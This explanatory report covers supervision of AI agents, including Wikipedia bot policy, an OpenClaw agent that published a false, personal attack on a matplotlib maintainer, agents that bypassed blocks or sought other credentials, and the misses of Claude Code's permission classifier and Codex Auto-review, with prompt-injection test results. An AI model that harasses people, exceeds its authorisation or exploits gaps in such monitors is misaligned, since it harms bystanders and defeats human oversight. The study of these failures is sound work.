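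*Rate limits* cap how much a program can do in a given time. If a computer allowed an agent 100 deletions a minute, removing 48,000 files would take eight hours, and the owner would probably notice. But an intentional clean-up of that size would take just as long. The problem is harder for a trading firm, because a limit low enough to stop a runaway program quickly may also block real customers on the busiest day of the year. Limiting the number of actions would not have prevented the PocketOS accident, which took a single request, so a limit has to reflect how much each action can destroy.

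*Spending limits* similarly miss some kinds of harm. CPO Magazine reported that Lemkin ran up $607 in extra Replit charges in about a week, including $200 in one day. A $50 daily cap would have controlled the bill and interrupted his work, but it would hardly have protected his data, because deleting a database costs almost nothing.

Developers can also have another program check each command, or require a person's consent for the most dangerous ones. Crane wanted hosting companies to ask for confirmation by a route that the agent couldn't use, such as a text message. Prisma's database tool blocks the most destructive commands from an AI agent until a person agrees. This works only if the agent uses the tool and the tool detects that it is an agent. At PocketOS the agent sent its request straight to Railway, so Railway would have had to ask for confirmation.

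## Bots on Wikipedia and AI agents in open-source projects

Everyone knew whose agent was responsible for the deletion at PocketOS, but an unsupervised program on a site that anyone may edit can belong to a stranger. Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and it now requires their operators to ask permission in public. Most open-source software projects, which publish their code and let anyone propose changes, have no such procedure. In February 2026, an AI agent with an unidentified owner published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

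### How a bot gets permission

Wikipedia's bot policy covers the English edition, and many other language editions have their own policies. The operator first creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name, and identifies their own account on the bot's user page. They may use a pseudonym, but they must answer questions about the bot and repair any damage it does.

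The operator then posts a public request that describes the task and how often and how fast the bot will run. They must also show that other editors want the work done. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, discusses the request and usually allows a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits. If the trial goes well, the group approves that one task. A completely new task usually needs another request.

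An approved bot normally gets a *bot flag*, which lifts some technical limits on the account and hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes that editors watch. A bot therefore gets less real-time oversight once it has passed its trial.

A bot should make at most 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval for a higher rate. Even at 20 edits a minute, keeping up with one bot would take three or four people working without a break if each edit took ten seconds to check. But the limit does keep a faulty bot from affecting more than 1,200 pages in its first hour, and editors can restore the earlier version of each page.

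Many bots have a stop button that other editors can press. If a bot doesn't have one, or if the matter is urgent, an administrator can block its account. A block works even if the operator is asleep and the bot is malfunctioning, because Wikipedia's own software rejects the edits.

The policy also keeps bots away from most work that requires judgement. An unsupervised bot generally may not correct spelling, since an odd spelling might be part of a quotation. It may undo vandalism if editors have accepted its rate of false alarms.

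### Did the bots fight?

Approving each bot separately does not guarantee that the bots will work well together. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people about 3 times each.

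Bots also made far more edits. About 2 in every 1,000 bot edits reverted another bot, compared with 79 in every 1,000 human edits that reverted another person. But the exchanges between bots lasted a long time. The typical gap between reverts was a month, and some pairs continued for years. In 46% of bot pairs on English Wikipedia, the reverted bot at some point reverted the other, compared with 9% of human pairs. Tsvetkova and her co-authors blamed the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate.

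Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most of these reverts were routine maintenance. In one of their examples, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on Japan–United States relations. Xqbot then updated an old address so that it led to the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the address back. This counts as one bot reverting another, but both bots were doing the same job, and only the human editors disagreed.

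Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven languages up to the end of 2016. They sorted the reverts by the short explanation attached to each edit and checked samples by hand. Fixing old addresses and maintaining links between languages accounted for 95.8% of them. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was more than 62 days old, and in 94% of cases the reverted bot never responded on the same page. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%.

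The 94% is consistent with the earlier finding that many pairs reverted each other, because Tsvetkova's group looked at each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at one article at a time. Two bots that follow renamed articles can revert each other on hundreds of pages without going back and forth on any single page.

The 0.5% depends partly on the years included. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days, removing language links that were redundant because a central database, Wikidata, now held them. The Bot Approvals Group had discussed and approved the task. Such large clean-ups reduce conflicts' share of the total, so the share may have been higher in the decade that Tsvetkova's group studied. Even so, the reply is convincing, because its strictest count left only about 3,000 suspicious reverts in seven languages over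 more than 15 years. Tsvetkova and her co-authors also believed that the conflict had ended when the links moved to Wikidata.

In every real conflict between bots that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already found and resolved the problem. Mathbot and FrescoBot formatted a link differently and undid each other's work from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. The conflict probably lasted so long because readers saw no difference. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two made 41 reverts on one page in four days. When editors complained, CyberBot II's operator quickly switched it off and fixed the bug.

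### AI agents that didn't ask

Wikipedia's editors designed these rules for programs that do one narrow task, often at high speed, but an AI agent can write about anything and edit as slowly as a person.

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating articles about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. The account then admitted that it was an AI agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents. Its operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The Bot Approvals Group is supposed to reject tasks that vague.

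One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the agent's account. Several days later the agent answered a question on its discussion page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. Code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, suggested that the operator had altered the agent. The agent then wrote a complaint about the editors' conduct, including that one of them had called it a "clanker". It lost access to the discussion page too.

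The agent's operator could stop the special string from working, whereas Wikipedia controlled the block. But the block covered only Wikipedia, and the agent kept complaining on its own blog. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the operator called the block an overreaction and said they "might have suggested" that the agent write about it, which makes the posts weaker evidence of what an agent does by itself.

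Wikipedia editors had been tightening the rules on AI text for months. In August 2025 they adopted a procedure for quickly deleting articles evidently written by AI. On March 20, 2026, they banned AI-generated text in new and existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support among the more than 40 editors who discussed the ban. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) notes that people may still use AI for copy-editing and translation.

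The new rule applies to the text no matter who submits it, so editors don't have to prove that an account belongs to a program, but they still have to recognise the text it covers. In June Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told AFP that AI was not trustworthy enough to edit directly (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). He suggested that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, which would leave every edit to a person.

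Some agents also use Wikipedia's computers without writing articles. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported on activity it had traced to OpenAI's agents. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) lists test edits in areas that readers don't see and changes to a citation tool, apparently meant to make it fetch data from other sites. The agents also tried and failed to compromise a note-taking tool. Their hundreds of thousands of queries to a Wikidata service may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone's data had leaked, but it complained that finding out whose agents these were took a lot of work.

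Agents have also edited small sites. Fortune (2026) reported that they made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to its code by opening a *pull request*, which a maintainer accepts or refuses.

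On February 10, 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a request to replace one function in an open-source project with a faster equivalent. The account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project had reserved this easy task for human newcomers, and it required a person who understood the change to take responsibility for any new code.

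The agent responded by publishing a blog post that named Shambaugh, accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. It linked to the post in the discussion of its pull request. According to Shambaugh, the agent had looked through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts. After another maintainer explained the policy, the agent published an apology but kept proposing code to other projects.

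Matplotlib's code review worked because a person looked at the agent's change and rejected it. But nobody had to approve what the agent published on its own site. The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too unreliable to be worth accepting from anyone.

About a week after the attack, someone published an anonymous statement as the agent's operator. The operator described the project as an experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find projects, propose fixes, answer comments and write a blog, then gave it very little guidance. When it reported a comment, they usually told it to reply without consulting them. They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it, "you should act more professional".

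So the agent did bring matters to a person, who told it to stop doing so. Safin and Balta's escalation, in which an agent refers a problem to a human, is useless if the human always sends it back.

The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down if the agent was right. The operator couldn't say which lines they had written and which the agent had added.

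Much of this can't be checked. Nobody has publicly confirmed who the operator is. The operator used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and the public doesn't know which model wrote the attack. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for about 59 hours and that the post appeared eight hours in. A program was therefore probably running the account, but a person could still have sent it one message suggesting the attack. The operator had a reason to deny doing so. Their description of how little they supervised the agent is more believable because it doesn't flatter them.

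### How a personal agent keeps running

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It is free and runs on people's own computers or on rented servers. A background program connects the owner's chat apps to a language model. When the owner sends a message, the program passes it to the model together with the agent's standing instructions and stored notes. The model outputs either an answer or an action to take, such as opening a web page or running a command. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step.

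An ordinary chatbot runs only when its user sends a message, but OpenClaw also has a *heartbeat*, which by default prompts the model every half hour to check a list of standing tasks and do anything that needs doing. That is 48 times a day, including 16 during an owner's eight hours of sleep. The owner or the agent can also schedule other jobs. The agent can edit the text files that contain its instructions and notes, so its behaviour can change without the owner rewriting anything.

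Someone harmed by such an agent may have no person to contact. Shambaugh could write to the agent that attacked him. OpenClaw's developers distribute the program but do not operate the copies and cannot switch them off. The company that supplies the model may know who pays the bill, but an owner can use models from several companies or run a downloaded model without involving any of them. GitHub's terms require a human to take responsibility for an automated account, but GitHub doesn't have to tell the public who that is.

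### What developers disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026 by Leon Staufer and colleagues, compared what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

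The index covers commercial products, using information that was public at the end of 2025, so some entries are probably out of date. A company with no listed test result may still have run tests. The index's findings about online behaviour matter more for sites like Wikipedia, because volunteers can't enforce a rule for agents without knowing which visitors are agents. Most of the agents did not identify themselves as AI by default, and at least six used technical details that made their traffic look like a person's browsing.

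### Identifiers, owners, logs and complaints

The simplest remedy is an *agent identifier*, a label that an agent shows to the sites it visits. Web software already sends a line of text called a user agent, which names the program making the request. Wikimedia has a long-standing policy on what this line should contain, partly to document where traffic comes from. However, any program can copy another's line. A digital signature is harder to fake, because the company behind the agent signs each request with a secret key and the site checks the signature against a public one. If the agents had used signatures, the Wikimedia Foundation would have avoided much of the work of identifying them.

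A signature can show which company's agent is visiting, but not who gave it the task. The agent would also need a registered owner to make that person identifiable. GitHub could require each automated account to display the account of the person responsible, as Wikipedia does, and suspend the automated account if that person stops answering.

An activity log would help after an incident. At matplotlib, it could have shown whether the operator sent a message just before the agent wrote its post. The log would have to record the agent's actions, not just its descriptions of them. CyberBot II, for example, described its edits as "Rescuing 1 sources" while it was deleting references.

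A public complaint route would give someone in Shambaugh's position a person to write to and a deadline for a reply. Wikipedia's bot operators must answer complaints on the site, and the Bot Approvals Group can withdraw approval from those who don't. That threat works because the operators want to keep editing, and it is weaker against an operator who can open another free account in five minutes.

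### Privacy, cost and evasion

People may have good reasons to keep their names off an agent, especially if it works on politics or health. TomWikiAssist posted what it said was its operator's full name without being asked. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' identities, and The Wikipedian points out that an agent could also invent a name and expose the wrong person. An agent's logs are even more sensitive, because a personal agent may read its owner's email all day.

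Wikipedia's use of pseudonyms partly addresses this objection. Geiger and Halfaker name operators known on the site as Xqt and Cyberpower678, and other editors can reach them without knowing who they are. A platform could hold a verified name privately and release it only on a court order, but it would then have to protect a list of names that hackers and governments might want.

Finding enough time to review agents is harder for small projects. Wikipedia has enough volunteers for an approvals committee, but one dispute about Mathbot's links still took two months and 17,500 words to settle. A software library with a single maintainer can't run trials for every agent. Automatic checks provide limited help. Norman (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, reviewed AI-generated pull requests to OpenStreetMap's website project and found that most passed its automated tests, so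 a person still has to read them.

These remedies all work less well when operators evade them, and careless or hostile operators are the least likely to register. Norman makes the same point about written AI policies, which help only people willing to read them. In March 2026, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that disguised where it was running. OpenClaw's code is public, so an owner can remove any identifier that its developers add.

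Identifiers could still be useful if they came with benefits. A site could give registered agents faster access, as Wikipedia does with flagged bots, and put strict limits on automated traffic that doesn't identify itself. But the site would have to detect that traffic, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 new accounts belong to agents, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the people. The detector would flag 180 agents and 196 people.

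A project can avoid having to detect agents by refusing contributions from all strangers. In February 2026 GitHub began letting projects switch off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. These settings also keep out human newcomers, for whom matplotlib had reserved the task.

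## Coding agents and the replacement of command-by-command approval

Matplotlib's maintainers had to judge only the code that an agent sent them. Someone who runs a coding agent also has to judge what it does on their computer while it writes the code. It may delete files, install software or send data to a website, and none of this has to appear in the finished code.

Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before almost every step of this kind. A developer who wanted a bug fixed might approve an edit, then a test run, then a library installation, and do this dozens of times a day. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if a person approves. During 2026 Anthropic moved most of these decisions to a second AI model, and OpenAI did much the same with its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic has published data on both arrangements, so Claude Code is the best-documented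 case of a program replacing a human approver.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. It measures the agent's work in *turns*, each of which starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

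The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may also have been trusting the agent with bigger jobs.

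People who had used the tool for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. That would be a move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The other interpretation is that experienced users supervise less. The Decoder, reporting the same figures, wrote in a heading that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

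The interruptions are limited evidence of careful monitoring. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of them, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The averages also cover all sessions, so they don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. The data covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had to average about five a day, which makes them an unusual group.

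Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on a software vendor's own Claude Code data, found that the median turn lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. In 83% of turns longer than that, a person was active for at most 30% of the time. The share is low partly because two minutes of typing is a smaller fraction of a 94-minute turn than of a three-minute one. Long turns also include a lot of waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

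*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, tests the two interpretations more directly. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than the others. If they were supervising in a better way, they might have reviewed the remaining requests more closely or set up more safeguards. The data are self-reported, but they favour the view that supervision of individual actions falls with experience.

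Intervening less often isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent that makes fewer errors needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting permission requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and in August that they accepted 97%.

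A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that users have stopped reading requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will accept 99.9% of them. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but they evidently read them.

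Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Many users had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which lets it do almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had the same kind of rule.

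The requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who agrees to it approves everything in the script. Incident reports leave out the sessions that went well, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

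In Wu's survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used their agents, which matters because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

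Developers who work on systems where a failure could hurt someone also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. But developers who inspected the exact code changes were more careful about several risky actions, including destructive commands.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline more than growing trust. A tool that asks less often after a hundred quick approvals may therefore be acting on a preference the user never had.

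### How the permission classifier works

Anthropic introduced *auto mode* in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team plan customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In this mode, a permission classifier takes over most approvals.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can read files and search for text without a check by the classifier, because neither changes anything. The agent can also run commands that the user has specifically allowed, and edit files inside the project folder, where the developer can review the changes later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

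The classifier has a fast stage and a slow one. In the fast stage, it gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Actions it doesn't flag go ahead. If it flags an action, it examines the same information again in the slow stage, reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. The slow stage takes more computation, but only flagged actions go through it.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, so the agent can't influence the classifier by claiming that the user has already agreed, and hidden instructions on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier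 can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can also write rules that always require their consent for a particular command.

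In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, leaving the user to decide what to do next. It is also meant to block an agent from searching for other login details after an error, as the agent at PocketOS did.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything before a review. The classifier will block actions that would break the limit, but it rereads the limit from the conversation each time. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the classifier no longer enforces the limit. Summer Yue's instruction to confirm first was lost in a similar way while an agent was working through her inbox. A rule written in the settings isn't lost when the conversation is shortened.

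### OpenAI's version

Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer where programs can reach only certain files and, by default, cannot use the network. It needs permission only to act outside the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends those requests to a second AI agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The share of actions referred to a person therefore fell from 7.2% to 0.03%.

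| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the check | Reading, edits inside the project, commands the user has specifically allowed | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the checking model receives | User's messages, agent's actions, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, its actions and their results |
| When repeated blocks stop it | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
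| Overreaching actions missed in the developer's tests | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

OpenAI wrote or generated its cases, while Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions, so the last row doesn't show that Codex's check is better. The Codex reviewer also receives the output of the agent's earlier actions, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, while Anthropic's check does not. The output gives the Codex reviewer more context but also exposes it to any misleading text the output contains.

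Neither design checks everything. Trębacz and her co-authors warn that a model hiding its aims could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review isn't involved, or make a harmful request look innocent.

### The March results

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a second Anthropic test, on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

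If an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous, auto mode would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones (9,990 × 0.004) and let 1.7 of the dangerous ones through (10 × 0.17). It would block the other 8.3, so about one in six of its blocks would stop a dangerous action.

The fast stage alone would be safer but far more disruptive. It wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. In the example, it would block about 850 harmless actions and let 0.7 dangerous ones through. Anthropic's addition of the slow stage avoids about 800 false alarms but lets roughly one more dangerous action through. That seems worthwhile for a hobby project but doubtful for an agent with access to a hospital's records.

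In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

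An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not. Auto mode missed most of the actions that exceeded those limits. This is worse than Anthropic's 17%, but the tasks were harder, so the two results don't contradict each other. More than a third of all the changes the agent made never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project, which suggests that the list of actions that skip the check may be the weakest part of the design.

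Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and given it more context, such as whether a deletion would destroy unsaved work. After Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested the system with artificial attacks, these changes cut the share that the system missed from 12% to 7%.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a specially prepared environment, where the researchers replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The researchers recorded whether the tester approved the command, but it never ran.

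The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers had approved and allowed only six they had rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column gives evidence on whether keeping a person as a second check would help. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, the testers caught about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

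The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one planted command, so the decline compares different people at different points, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through requests fastest. Still, the decline fits what psychologists have found about watching for rare events.

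But approval fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers let about five in six dangerous commands through even when they were fresh. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage, and a break would not fix either problem.

### How far the comparison goes

Anthropic studied its own product and published the results to support a change it wanted to make. The researchers counted approvals of planted commands, a measure that leaves little room for interpretation. But Anthropic chose the commands, and the classifier might have done worse on other kinds.

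The testers also had nothing at stake, and a developer whose own customer database is at risk might read more carefully. But even if such developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half of the classifier's 89%. Wu's survey suggests that many developers approve real requests without looking closely.

The experiment did not test careful expert review. An experienced engineer who understands the system, reads each command and has only five to approve that day could do far better than 13.6%, and possibly better than the classifier. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

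The comparison also doesn't cover harmless commands. Someone who rejected every request would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison of usefulness would need to count how many harmless commands the testers rejected.

Outside the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. An AI model rated how severe any harm in each session was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

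These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each group involve serious harm. If the safety system flags all of those plus enough harmless ones to total 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the flagging was uneven in this way. Auto mode was also still optional, so the people using it may have had different habits or jobs. The result agrees with the experiment but adds only a little evidence.

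Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it will read. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Without any permission checks, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so this test mainly measured the models' own resistance. Auto-review made more difference for Codex, against which 19.03% of attempts succeeded without it. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

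In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has long written about these attacks, accepted the main conclusion that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a harmful outside package as an ordinary part of testing.

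The evidence strongly supports the claim that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than a person who approves requests out of habit. The number that get through also depends on how many the agent attempts. In the experiment, the testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the classifier let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through. An agent that no longer stops for approval can do much more work in a day, but probably not eight times as much for most users.

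### The change of default

From August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time message asking whether to switch. Large companies and customers who pay by usage could opt in. By November 12, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions launched by scripts or set up to comply with US health privacy law still start in manual mode. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps, whose users may know much less about commands than programmers do.

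Administrators can turn auto mode off, and anyone can go back to manual approval by pressing two keys. But many people keep a product's default settings, so the new default probably moved more people away from manual approval than the option had since March.

A quarter of sessions previously started with no checks at all. Auto mode gives users who worked that way more supervision, although by a program, but gives less to those who had been reading every request, unless they switch back. Anthropic benefits commercially from a tool that stops less often. The company reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

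### Should every action need approval?

Anthropic argued in its February study against laws requiring a person to approve every action. It wrote that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wanted regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. The August experiment strengthened the case against such laws, because a company whose staff behaved like the testers would comply while approving 86% of dangerous commands.

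Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society agree that routine approval works badly, but they blame the design of the agents. In their 2026 paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The argument starts with the user's workload. The user has to get a job done and also check the agent's work, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The user takes shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over months, the user also gets less practice at the work, and so becomes worse at spotting mistakes. This extends Bainbridge's argument about operators of automated plants to people who write software.

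Coding agents also pose a risk that chemical plants didn't. AI companies can use people's approvals to train later models. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for sounding confident and for presenting simplified plans that are easy to approve. Supervisors would then get worse at supervising, and agents would become harder to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop. Their evidence comes mainly from chatbots, where users have preferred models that flatter them, and it doesn't show that the loop is already happening in coding agents.

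One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions they have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. Another objection is that clearer explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues think they would help but not be enough, because users rarely study explanations closely and the explanations can be wrong.

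Their remedies fall to two groups of people. Developers could:

- ask users to record their own view before showing them the agent's recommendation;
- group related changes so that a person can judge them together;
- leave routine checks to software and save people's attention for decisions that need judgement.

Employers could require breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They could also make sure the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it quickly.

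Mitchell and her co-authors also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did in its experiment. A company could do this routinely. If a developer handles 100 requests a day and one in 200 is a harmless fake, the developer will meet about ten fakes in a month of 20 working days. A careful reviewer who catches 80% would find eight of them, while someone like the August testers would find one or two. The fakes might also keep reviewers alert by making bad requests less rare. But Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that this would be a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the scores to punish people instead of giving them a rest.

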